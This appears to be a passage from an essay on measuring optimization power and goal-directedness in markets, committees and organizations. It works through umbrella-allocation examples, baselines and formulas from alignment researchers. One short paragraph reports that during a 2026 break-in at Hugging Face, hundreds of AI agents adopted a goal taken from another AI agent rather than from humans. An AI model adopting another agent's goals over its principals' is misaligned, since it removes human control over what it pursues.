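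The theorem shows what could happen, and a particular market may behave much better. For example, a representative consumer exists if everyone has identical tastes and spends each extra pound in the same proportions. One also exists when tastes differ, if each person's spending proportions don't change with income and each person's share of total income is fixed. If Alice and Bob each always had half the market's wealth, their market would buy like one person who valued peppers and mushrooms equally. But a rise in the price of mushrooms increases the wealth share of whoever owns more of them, so the shares seldom stay fixed.

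A representative consumer's preferences may correctly predict every purchase and still be the wrong ones for scoring the market. Kirman reports a numerical example by Michael Jerison with two consumers who have fixed shares of total income. The representative prefers situation a to situation b, but both real consumers prefer b to a. An investigator who scored the market by the representative's utility would therefore count a move from b to a as an improvement, even though it made both consumers worse off.

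A change in the rules can also make a representative inaccurate. Kirman cites Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe's study of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. New requirements affect only some investors, so the market after the change needs a different representative. The same problem can affect perturbation tests, because a goal fitted to a market's behaviour before a disturbance may not fit its behaviour afterwards.

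Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require a closer match between the representative and the population. The representative's utility from the average allocation must equal the weighted average of people's utilities, and its utility function must have the same general form as theirs. Jackson and Yariv prove that, for private goods, this is possible only if utility is linear in consumption, so that the hundredth loaf is worth as much as the first.

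Average utility can't always be calculated from the average amount of money. Suppose two people count equally and each gets utility equal to the square root of their money. If both have £50, their average utility is about 7.1. If one has £100 and the other has nothing, their average utility is 5, although the average amount of money is still £50.

Shared goods cause a different difficulty. Jackson and Yariv consider people who differ in caution, but whose individual willingness to take proportional risks doesn't change with the size of the reward. If an investigator adds their utilities, the group can become more willing to take such risks as the shared reward grows. Suppose two of these people have risk-aversion coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, where a higher number means more caution, and their utilities get equal weights. The combined coefficient is 0.5 when the shared reward is 1, but only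 about 0.24 when it is 100.

Inferred goals can still be useful despite these results. For example, a representative consumer may predict next month's tomato sales quite well. But using that consumer's utility to measure how well the market serves its members requires separate evidence.

### Committees that contradict themselves

Even if an organization's members vote on its goals, the results may be inconsistent, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma.

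Suppose a committee of three decides whether to grant a building permit. The law requires it to grant the permit if the building is safe and the road can carry the extra traffic, and to refuse it otherwise.

| Member | Is the building safe? | Can the road cope? | Grant the permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Carmen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

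Each member's views are consistent, but a majority believes the building is safe, a majority believes the road can cope, and a majority would refuse the permit. The committee grants the permit if it votes on the reasons and applies the law to the results, but refuses it if it votes only on the conclusion. An investigator who wants to know whether the committee achieved its own goal has to know which procedure it uses, and the committee may not have written one down.

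List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For connected questions like these, no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, gives every member equal influence, and treats every question in the same way. Voting on the reasons first avoids the contradiction because it treats the conclusion differently from the reasons.

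Scoring a system requires a ranking of outcomes, and Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns how to combine several people's rankings into one. Suppose three people rank spending on repairs, buses and parks. Asha ranks them in that order, Boris prefers buses to parks to repairs, and Carmen prefers parks to repairs to buses. Two of them prefer repairs to buses, two prefer buses to parks, and two prefer parks to repairs. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so "an outcome at least as good as the actual one" has no clear meaning, and its probability can't be calculated.

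Arrow showed that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem without introducing another. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete group ranking with no cycles. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever every member does, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how the members rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one member a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. An organization whose rankings always met these conditions would therefore have something very like a central agent.

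Members' rankings can still be combined consistently in some cases, because real members don't hold every possible set of rankings. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as deadlines of 20, 30 and 40 days, and on either side of their favourite, each member prefers the closer deadlines. Majority voting among an odd number of people then gives a consistent ranking. The investigator can also ask how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out. Adding up strengths of feeling requires deciding how much one person's feeling counts against another's, and someone outside the organization may have to decide that.

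### Scoring a market that has no purpose

Friedrich Hayek objected to the idea that a market has an overall goal. He suggested keeping the word "economy" for arrangements that serve specified ends, such as a household or a firm, and calling the market order a "catallaxy", from a Greek word for exchange (Hayek, 1968). A household can feed its children before it buys a new carpet, but a catallaxy has no common list of needs, and nothing in it guarantees that one family's food will come before another's carpet.

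James Buchanan's *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982) argues that the market's allocation of goods can't exist independently of the trading that produces it. Buchanan thought even the market's defenders conceded too much when they compared it to the work of an all-knowing designer. He denies that people have utility functions that a designer could use to copy the allocation, because he thinks they find out what they will choose only when they face the choice. If he is right, Negishi's weighted sum doesn't exist before people trade, so it can describe a market afterward but can't be what the market was maximizing.

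This is a good reason not to call a score the market's success at its own purpose, but an observer can still score the market. A doctor can rank climates by how many people they make ill without supposing that the weather has aims. Likewise, an observer can ask how far a food market improves children's diets, even if no trader has ever thought about it. Hayek's own defence of markets also relies on such a standard. According to Sugden's *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, Hayek admired the price system as a spontaneous order that solves a basic economic problem, and one can ask how well it does so.

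The observer then has to defend the ordering. In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) describe a competitive market's weights as "one dollar one vote" and offer an alternative closer to "one person one vote". They build on the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal to count the smallest improvement a person can notice as equal for everybody.

In their example, two colleagues want the same reserved parking space, and one of them uses a wheelchair. Pareto efficiency doesn't settle who should get it, because whoever loses the space is worse off. But a few extra steps may be barely noticeable to the colleague who can walk and a serious obstacle to the other, so Edgeworth's rule gives the space to the wheelchair user. The approach requires measuring what people notice, and people who want the space have a reason to exaggerate. It is still a real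 alternative to counting money, and the two could rank the same market outcomes in opposite orders.

A recent proposal for automated economies counts money. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, imagines an economy in which no human works in production or management, and takes its objective to be consumption weighted by market price. If xᵢ is the amount of product i that reaches consumers and pᵢ is the price at which they buy exactly that amount, the objective is

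$$\sum_i p_i x_i$$

People in effect vote for products by buying them, and McAllester treats the economy's response to their purchases as a form of alignment with human values.

McAllester then uses a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show how separate agents could pursue this objective. Products that factories use but consumers never buy have no market price, so the calculation assigns them "shadow prices". In McAllester's model, an arrangement of production passes the test for an optimum exactly when there is a set of shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit.

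Suppose a loaf takes one bag of flour and sells for £2, while a cake takes two bags and sells for £5. If flour has a shadow price of £2 a bag, bread breaks even and each cake earns a profit of £1. For the planner, baking one more cake means baking two fewer loaves, which loses £4 of bread and gains £5 of cake. The planner's net gain equals the baker's profit, so a baker who knows only the prices moves production in the direction the planner would choose. As more cakes are sold, their price falls, and the profit disappears when a cake sells for £4.

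The proposal gives an observer a definite ordering without requiring anyone to know people's utilities. McAllester admits that it gives the rich more votes than the poor, although the poor have more pressing needs. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if every consumer had the same basic income. McAllester also mentions differences in health. Even with equal incomes, a person who needs expensive medicine would have fewer votes left for everything else.

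The model's test can also miss the benefit of introducing a new product, because the model sets a market price of zero for anything consumers aren't offered. McAllester acknowledges that an arrangement can pass the test when a better one exists.

Total price-weighted consumption is also a poor score when prices move a lot. Suppose a town buys 100 loaves a day at £1 each, and the bakers cut production to 80, which pushes the price up to £2. Price-weighted consumption rises from £100 to £160 although there is less bread. McAllester's test avoids this by holding prices fixed when evaluating small changes, so losing 20 loaves counts as a loss of £20. Comparing two very different years would also require one set of prices for both, or a shortage could raise the score.

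## Choosing a baseline and calculating a score in bits

After choosing an ordering, the investigator needs a baseline to calculate a score. Suppose eight people want umbrellas and there are only four, all identical. One person would pay £1 for an umbrella, another £2, and so on up to £8, and nobody has any use for a second one. We rank allocations by the total value of the umbrellas to the people who get them, measured in money as in McAllester's proposal.

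There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight. If a lottery would otherwise have decided who gets an umbrella, all 70 are equally likely, and the lottery is the baseline. Yudkowsky's 2008 measure gives an outcome x the score

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

where P₀ is the probability under the baseline.

In the best allocation, the people who value umbrellas at £5, £6, £7 and £8 get them, for a total of £26. Only one of the 70 allocations does this well, so it scores log₂ 70, or 6.13 bits. The second-best allocation gives an umbrella to the £4 person instead of the £5 person. It loses only 3.8% of the value, but two allocations, including this one, are at least as good, so the score drops by one bit to 5.13. An allocation worth £23 has 88% of the maximum value, but seven allocations are worth at least that much, so it scores only 54% of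 the maximum bits.

A market may not produce the same outcome every time, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability under the system. An auction that finds the best allocation nine times out of ten, and the second-best otherwise, scores 6.03 bits.

By the same calculation, the lottery itself averages 1.25 bits, although it isn't steering towards anything, so a single result of one or two bits is very weak evidence of optimization. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that even a higher score can be evidence against optimization. If any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that there isn't one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

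### Why bigger systems get higher scores

Now suppose there are 50 umbrellas and 100 people, who value them at £1 to £100. There are about 10²⁹ possible allocations, so the best one scores about 96 bits. The second-best again scores one bit less, although this time it loses only £1 of the £3,775 total value. A large market can therefore fall well short of its best outcome and still score many times higher than a small market that reaches its own.

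Dividing by the number of people helps, but the best allocation still scores 0.77 bits per person in the small market and 0.96 in the large one. Another option is to divide each score by the highest possible score. The runner-up then gets 84% in the small market and 99% in the large one, which at least reflects that the mistake matters less in the large market.

The score also depends on the number of occasions. If the eight people hold a new auction every day and always reach the best allocation, their score for the year is 2,237 bits, measured against a daily lottery. That is a reasonable total for the year's steering, but it grows with every auction even though the auctions don't get any better. Comparisons between systems should therefore use the score per occasion.

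Scores don't always add up across separate markets either. Suppose two of the eight-person markets each end with the runner-up. Their separate scores add up to 10.26 bits. But if the investigator ranks the two markets together by total value, the pair scores only 9.26 bits, because other combinations also reach £50, such as £26 in one market and £24 in the other. The separate scores add up only if the ordering requires an equally good result in each market. An investigator who wants one score for a whole city has to decide whether a gain in one district can make up for a loss in another.

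A commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) suggested using regret, which avoids most of these difficulties. Regret is the gap between the best possible result and the actual one, expressed as a difference or a ratio. The runner-up's regret is £1 in both markets, or 3.8% of the maximum in the small one and 0.03% in the large one. Regret doesn't need a baseline, but without one, a system gets credit for results that would have happened anyway. For example, the lottery gets 69% of the maximum value on average in the small market and 67% in the large one.

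High scores are also hard to estimate. An investigator who can't list every allocation might simulate a million lotteries and count how many do at least as well as the market. This works only up to about 20 bits, because a one-in-a-million result may not turn up in a million tries. Beyond that, the investigator has to assume something about the shape of the distribution. In the large umbrella market, the lottery's total value roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of £2,525 and a standard deviation of about £145, but the curve fits poorly at the extreme end and would give the best allocation about 58 bits instead of 96. Yudkowsky acknowledged that we can't calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and saw the measure as a standard for judging more practical methods.

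### Four baselines for the same umbrellas

The lottery isn't the only reasonable baseline. The table gives scores for the same two allocations under four different ones.

| What would have happened otherwise | Best allocation | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draw for each umbrella, so one person can win several | 7.4 bits | 6.4 bits |
| Lottery with at most one umbrella each | 6.1 bits | 5.1 bits |
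| The same lottery, but the £1 and £2 people don't bother to enter | 3.9 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Random pairs share one umbrella, and whoever values it more keeps it | 2.1 bits | 1.3 bits |

The first two rows both describe a random allocation, but their scores differ by more than one bit. The last row assumes only that two people can sensibly decide which of them should have an umbrella. There are 105 ways to divide eight people into pairs. In 24 of them, each of the four keenest people is paired with one of the other four, which leads to the best allocation.

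Pairing lowers the best allocation's score by exactly one bit per umbrella compared with the ordinary lottery. In the large market, the score falls from 96 bits to 46, so more than half of the market's apparent optimization power could have come from fifty separate conversations, with no prices and no contact between the pairs. If the pairs could also trade with one another, and this led to the best allocation nine times out of ten, the market's score would fall to 0.15 bits.

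Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to presume a base level of intelligence when they judge solutions, so an obvious solution doesn't impress them, even if a random process would almost never find it. Choosing a more realistic baseline makes the same correction explicit.

The right baseline depends on what the investigator wants to know, and readers can't interpret a score without knowing which baseline was used. If a charity is deciding whether to replace its lottery with an auction, the lottery is the right baseline. The paired baseline is better for measuring what a large market adds to the bargaining its members could do by themselves.

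### Taking the optimizer away

With the umbrellas, we could stipulate what would have happened otherwise. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that choosing this baseline is the weak point of Yudkowsky's measure. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns. To measure the friend's optimization power, you compare the arrival with what would happen if the friend turned at random at each junction.

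But you don't believe that the friend turns at random, so to construct the baseline you have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else you know about the city and the car. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would first need to detect agents in order to determine what to forget. He therefore sees the measure as a way to check an agent you have already found, not as a way to find one.

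Altair replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time, and that it is useful. For example, you can judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation. He also suggested comparing what a system did with all the paths it could have taken. These include the optimizer's own path, but it makes little difference to the average. This comparison still requires a probability for each path, and Altair accepts that optimization may only be meaningful relative to some expectation. Demski agreed that people can do this kind of forgetting in many cases but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version exists.

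Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) had already raised a similar difficulty. An absent optimizer could mean one whose matter has disappeared, one that is present but does nothing, or one that never existed. Choosing between these is easier for an AI in a box than for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI whose only contact with the world is a network cable, for example, the baseline would treat every possible signal along the cable as equally likely.

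Altair had three objections. First, many optimizing systems, such as car factories, have no clear list of outputs. Second, treating all outputs as equally likely needs a justification. Third, random outputs may be a poor stand-in for doing nothing, because they can do a lot of damage. For example, a car with random steering and acceleration hits things, while a car without a driver stays where it is.

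The last objection matters for distributed systems, because random behaviour by members can make the baseline much worse than inactivity. If pharmacists handed out medicines at random, they would kill people. A real pharmacy would score very high against that baseline just for avoiding deaths that the baseline itself introduced. Economists have used traders who bid at random as a baseline, but this is a milder case, because such traders can at worst waste some opportunities to trade.

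For an economy, a "no market" baseline is also ambiguous. If a city's food market closed tomorrow, people might barter, queue for rations, rely on relatives or leave. If the market had never existed, the city probably wouldn't exist either. The investigator also has to rank outcomes by something that exists with or without the market, such as how much people eat. The price of bread wouldn't work, because bread has no price without a market for it.

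Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline that spreads probability over different outcomes. Defining "no market" as everyone keeping what they already have doesn't provide one. Suppose the four umbrellas start out with the people who value them least. Without trade, the total value is certain to be £10, so the baseline probability of anything better is zero. Any improvement then scores infinity, and a market that reaches £11 gets the same score as one that reaches £26.

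A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* said that working out the default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good measure should reflect this. To do so, it needs a default probability of tacos turning up in each place, but choosing those probabilities already settles most of the question of how hard tacos are to get.

Demski's objection matters less when the investigator has already drawn the system's boundary by disturbing the system and watching what recovers. The measure is then needed only to quantify how strongly a known market or office steers outcomes. The investigator can also choose baselines that someone could put into practice, such as last year's rules or a rationing scheme, and report scores against more than one.

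Demski has proposed an alternative that relies on honest beliefs instead of deliberate forgetting. You see someone as optimizing for a goal if, on learning what they chose, you would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. He calls this endorsement. Someone who knows nothing about the eight people would copy the auction's allocation of umbrellas, since it is probably better than her own guess. This test only gives a yes or no, but Demski suggests ranking the choosers you endorse. The auction ranks above a well-informed friend if you would still follow the auction after hearing the friend's recommendation, but wouldn't follow the friend after hearing the auction's result. He has not yet shown that such rankings are always consistent.

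### Measures that use a utility function

Yudkowsky's measure only uses an ordering. If the investigator also has a utility function, there are other ways to calculate a score.

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) starts from the way efficient codes work. Morse code uses a single dot for E, which is common, and four symbols for Q, which is rare. In general, the best code for a given set of probabilities uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P. Wentworth picks a set of probabilities in which better outcomes are more likely, whatever their real chances are. Optimizing the world then means moving it into states that this code can describe briefly. For a utility function u, the probabilities are

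$$P(x) \propto 2^{a\,u(x)}$$

where a is any positive number. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by a bits.

This definition suits distributed systems because it doesn't need a separate optimizer. The investigator can compare the expected description length on Monday and Friday without deciding which part of the system caused the change. But the number of bits depends on *a*, which is arbitrary. If *a* is 1 and utility is value in pounds, going from the lottery's average of £18 to the best allocation saves 8 bits. If utility is value in pence, it saves 800 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that these bits are just expected utility on another scale, so they can't be used to compare a market with an office.

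In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair tried to measure how fast expected utility is rising at a given moment:

$$\frac{1}{|E[u]|}\,\frac{dE[u]}{dt}$$

Altair wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to make expected utility grow exponentially, since an optimizer can use its gains to improve itself. One commenter disagreed, arguing that exponential growth should come from increasing power. Altair felt that the absolute value was ad hoc.

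For a single change, the equivalent score is the gain divided by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. In the umbrella example, this is 8/18, or 0.44. But if the group also receives £40 however the umbrellas are allocated, the score falls to 8/58, or 0.14. The £40 makes no difference to any choice among allocations, so it shouldn't affect the score.

Another commenter suggested dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the available options. The standard deviation for the 70 allocations is £3.46, so the best one scores 2.31. Adding £40 to every outcome or switching to pence doesn't change the score. The score still grows with the size of the system, though more slowly than the number of bits does. The best allocation in the 100-person market scores 8.6.

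*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also considers a score based on the share of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The best umbrella allocation is £16 above the worst and accounts for 1/35 of the total, which gives 5.13 bits. Adding an imaginary disaster with zero probability can change this score, even though an event that can't happen shouldn't affect it. The post warns that such an addition could make the score arbitrarily low. By its own formula, though, the best allocation's score would rise towards 6.13 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's, as the disaster got worse, because the differences between real outcomes would become tiny compared with their distance from the disaster.

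Scott Garrabrant, another AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring optimization by the least disturbance that could have achieved a result this good. His measure looks at every probability distribution p′ with an expected utility at least as high as the system's, and finds the one closest to the baseline p₀:

$$\min_{p'} \; \sum_x p_0(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p_0(x)}{p'(x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hledík and colleagues used for natural selection. Disruption that didn't help adds nothing to a system's score, so if a market disrupts a whole city while moving one umbrella, only the improvement from moving the umbrella counts. When expected utility falls, a matching formula gives a negative score based on the least disturbance needed to get back to where things started.

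A problem with this formula is that it gives an infinite score to any system that always reaches the exact optimum, as small markets in a laboratory or on paper may well do. In the umbrella example, the lowest-scoring distribution that averages £25 gives the best allocation about 84% of the time and spreads the remaining probability over the other 69 allocations, which scores 2.7 bits. To average £26, a distribution has to give the best allocation every time. The other 69 allocations then have probability zero in p′ but 1/70 in the baseline, so the sum is infinite.

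Swapping the two distributions in the formula fixes this. The best allocation then scores 6.13 bits, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure, and the second-best scores 3.7. The table compares the results, using the ordinary lottery as the baseline.

| Measure | Best allocation (£26) | Runner-up (£25) |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 6.1 bits | 5.1 bits |
| Wentworth, one bit per pound | 8 bits | 7 bits |
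| Altair, for a single change | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Garrabrant | Infinite | 2.7 bits |
| Garrabrant with the distributions swapped | 6.1 bits | 3.7 bits |

All six measures rank the best allocation first, but they differ in how much weight they give the missing pound. Even the measures in bits don't share a unit, so an investigator has to use the same formula for every system in a comparison.

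### What the six requirements prove

An August 2023 follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examined whether any formula could have six desirable properties. The formula would calculate a score from a finite set of outcomes, a baseline, a utility function and the probabilities that result from an action. The score should change continuously as any of these inputs change. It should stay the same if we multiply every utility by the same positive number or add the same amount to every utility. It should be zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for an action with higher expected utility. The score for a gamble between two actions should be the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each action.

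The follow-up proves that any measure with all six properties is expected utility in disguise. It always has the form

$$\frac{E_a[u] - E_0[u]}{s}$$

where E₀ is the average under the baseline, E_a is the average under the action, and s is a positive scale that depends on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. With a lottery as the baseline, the best umbrella allocation scores 8/s and the runner-up scores 7/s. Whatever the scale, the ratio is 8 to 7, which we could have worked out from the prices alone.

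The six requirements are consistent with one another but conflict with a seventh, informal one, which is that the measure should be interesting and not behave strangely. The follow-up presents the proof as fairly strong evidence that no formula meets all seven, but notes that a clever choice of scale might still be useful. One candidate is dividing by the standard deviation, although this fails when utility doesn't vary under the baseline. The proof also takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

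Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria: continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, and higher scores for higher expected utility. As an example of the last failure, suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst and the best.

| Action | Expected utility | Average score |
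|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Even chance of worst or best | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The gamble gets more bits even though it is the worse choice, because the ordering doesn't include the fact that the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best. An investigator who compares hospitals or power grids by their average score in bits could therefore favour the ones that sometimes do very well and sometimes fail completely.

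Garrabrant's measure drops the requirement about gambles and keeps the other five. A gamble's score then depends on the whole set of probabilities and isn't an average of the scores of single outcomes. This is a drawback for someone who observes a market only once, because using the formula requires knowing what the market would do on average.

There are also reasons to doubt the requirements themselves. One reader imagined someone maximizing their income who can either take a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays better, the requirements give it the higher score, although getting away with robbery may be much harder. Someone replied that it was reasonable to want a measure of how difficult a result is to achieve instead of how desirable it is, but that we may only want to credit useful optimization. The follow-up mentions Altair's position that optimization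 concerns orderings, not utility functions. On that view, Yudkowsky's measure never needed to meet the requirements about expected utility.

For a distributed system, the choice of measure may depend on what the investigator knows. If the investigator has only an ordering of outcomes, as may be the case for an office with a written list of priorities, Yudkowsky's measure is the only one of these that applies. If the outcomes have prices or other numerical values, the gain over the baseline is easier to interpret than bits, and the investigator can report both.

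### Counting the cost

An easy task can have a high score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two programs that each output ten million binary digits. One has to make all the digits the same, and the other has to produce a recording of a nice song. Only two strings meet the first condition, so meeting it scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code are enough. The song program is much harder to write but scores fewer bits, because many more strings would make a nice song.

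Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed. He concluded that how impressive a solution seems to us is a more complicated quantity, which we should define in terms of optimization power.

A score of k bits corresponds to 2ᵏ random tries. For example, it takes 70 lotteries, on average, to hit the best allocation of four umbrellas. If someone kept the best of several tries, we can also ask how many tries would best explain the result. For the second-best allocation the answer is 48, since with more tries the best allocation would probably have turned up, and with fewer even the second-best becomes unlikely. For the best allocation there is no finite answer, because more tries always make it more likely.

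In the 100-person market, a computer that ran a billion lotteries a second would take about three trillion years to find the best allocation. An auctioneer could find it by raising the price £1 at a time until only fifty people were still interested. If everyone drops out when the price reaches what an umbrella is worth to them, this takes fifty announcements.

Dividing the bits by the resources used, as Yudkowsky suggested for measuring intelligence, can make a weak method look almost as efficient as a strong one. In the eight-person market, the auctioneer needs only four announcements, so the auction gets 1.53 bits per announcement. A single lottery draw averages 1.25 bits, although it usually leaves the umbrellas with the wrong people. A second draw would add much less than the first, and after that each extra bit requires roughly doubling the number of draws.

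It is more informative to compare the costs of reaching the same result. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, do this for living things. Their search efficiency is

$$\log_{10} \frac{\text{cost of a random walk to the goal}}{\text{cost of the organism's own route}}$$

so a score of 2 means that the organism reaches its goal at a hundredth of the cost of random search. They applied it to models of amoeba-like cells crawling towards a chemical signal and of flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium. Even on assumptions chosen to underestimate the organisms, they found that these were between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficient as random search. That is a range from about 2.3 to 21 on their scale. The flatworm is a useful precedent for distributed systems, because many cells rebuild the head together.

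We can calculate the same ratio for the umbrellas if we count an announcement as equal to a lottery. The ratio is 70 to 4 for the small market, which gives a search efficiency of 1.2. The large market's search efficiency is about 27, so this measure also grows with size. It also depends on a baseline, because the investigator has to decide what the random search may try and how much each step counts. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that observers define the spaces in which organisms solve problems. If a random search could also give umbrellas to people in the next town, who don't want them, it would take much longer, and the same auction would seem more efficient.

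The score may already account for some of the resources a system uses. In *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that Yudkowsky's measure covers computing time implicitly, because a system that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing. An AI that would be destroyed in a year couldn't get a good score by exhaustive search. The measure covers a resource only if using it affects the outcome being scored. Suppose the umbrella auction costs £2 to run, and the ordering subtracts that from the total value. The best allocation is then worth £24, which four of the 70 lottery results would match or beat, so the score falls from 6.13 bits to 4.13. If the ordering ignores the £2, the score doesn't change. Once the ordering includes the £2, dividing the score by it as well would count it twice.

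What counts as a resource also depends on the goal. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* argued that something is a resource only if you could have used it for something else you care about. Dividing by resources therefore makes sense for intermediate goals but not for everything a person ultimately cares about. Two hours of haggling count as a resource used if outcomes are ranked only by umbrellas, but they might not if the traders come partly for the company.

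A score can also account for the work that went into making the system. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes Yudkowsky's view that we could divide optimization power by the amount of prior optimization instead of by resources. He used the chess computer Deep Blue to show how much the accounting can matter. Its programmers optimized the machine once, while the machine had to optimize every game separately. Similarly, somebody designs an auction once and thousands of traders then use it. If the investigator counts the whole design effort against the first day of trading, the market will look very inefficient. If the investigator leaves that effort out, the traders get credit for the designer's work.

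## Testing whether the system acts as if it had a goal

A system can get a high score by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Very few rocks would stop the water as well, so this one would score a good many bits. To find out whether a market or a ministry scores high by accident, as the rock does, or because it acts as if it had a goal, an investigator can check whether assuming a goal helps to predict what it does.

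The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. For Dennett, we are justified in ascribing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behavior. This criterion suits distributed systems because we can apply it without finding a mind that holds the goal.

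During a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that came from another AI agent, not from any human. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites this case against the old objection that only the person operating software has goals, not the software itself.

### A goal for every behaviour

A utility function that assigns 1 to the complete record of a system's actions and 0 to everything else makes the system look perfectly rational. A function that gives every outcome the same utility also works, because no action could then be a mistake. Even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which fits the goal of setting the room to 20°.

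The goal doesn't have to be so contrived. Physicists can accurately predict the path of a thrown stone by supposing that it minimizes a quantity called action, which depends on the stone's speed and height along its path. But Newton's laws give the same curve without a goal. A looser goal predicts the path less well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that someone who says a stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls along a parabola.

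*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to avoid trivial goals. One is to prevent goals from referring to the system's own actions. If a permit office's goal can only concern accidents in the town's buildings, "stamp exactly these 412 applications" isn't a possible goal. The other is to allow goals that refer to actions but penalize complicated ones, such as one that lists 412 applications.

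### Penalizing complicated goals

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent has a goal and mostly chooses the actions that best achieve it. Every candidate rule and goal starts with some probability, which can be lower for those that take longer to write down. If devices and agents are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

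$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{G}{G + D}$$

where G is the average probability that the candidate goals gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same average for the candidate rules.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device ("heat the room if it is too cold") takes about as many words as describing it by a goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"). The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, even when the network only reacts to the current position without searching ahead.

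Orseau and colleagues tried the comparison on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four balloons. Each candidate goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each candidate rule determined the next move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. We can convert their results into odds.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
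| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Reaching a balloon by the clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than reaching one directly. The balloon at the end of the clumsy route was hard to reach, so the system would have been very unlikely to get there by accident.

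The last row shows that the method can favor an explanation that predicts worse than chance. Encoding 100 random moves takes 200 bits if you treat the four directions as equally likely, 204 bits with the device explanation, and 208 with the agent explanation. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. An investigator should therefore also compare the winning explanation with chance.

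The result also depends on which goals are on the list. When the triangle followed the walls, the device explanation won easily, but the four candidate goals didn't include avoiding walls, which is a goal one might attribute to the triangle.

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation fitted this path better if the triangle's goal had to stay the same throughout, but the agent explanation fitted far better if the goal could occasionally change. An investigator studying a ministry would need to allow for such changes, since a new government may give it new goals.

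Penalizing length alone doesn't fully separate agents from devices. "Do whatever best achieves this goal" is a rule for choosing actions, and it takes hardly more space to write down than the goal alone. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing the time needed to calculate each action. But if this time penalty applies only to devices, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose penalizing goals more heavily to compensate.

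Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a score built on a similar comparison. Suppose we have a goal U and some beliefs about the world. Let C* be the complexity of the simplest policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does. The score is

$$g = C^{*} - C(U) - B$$

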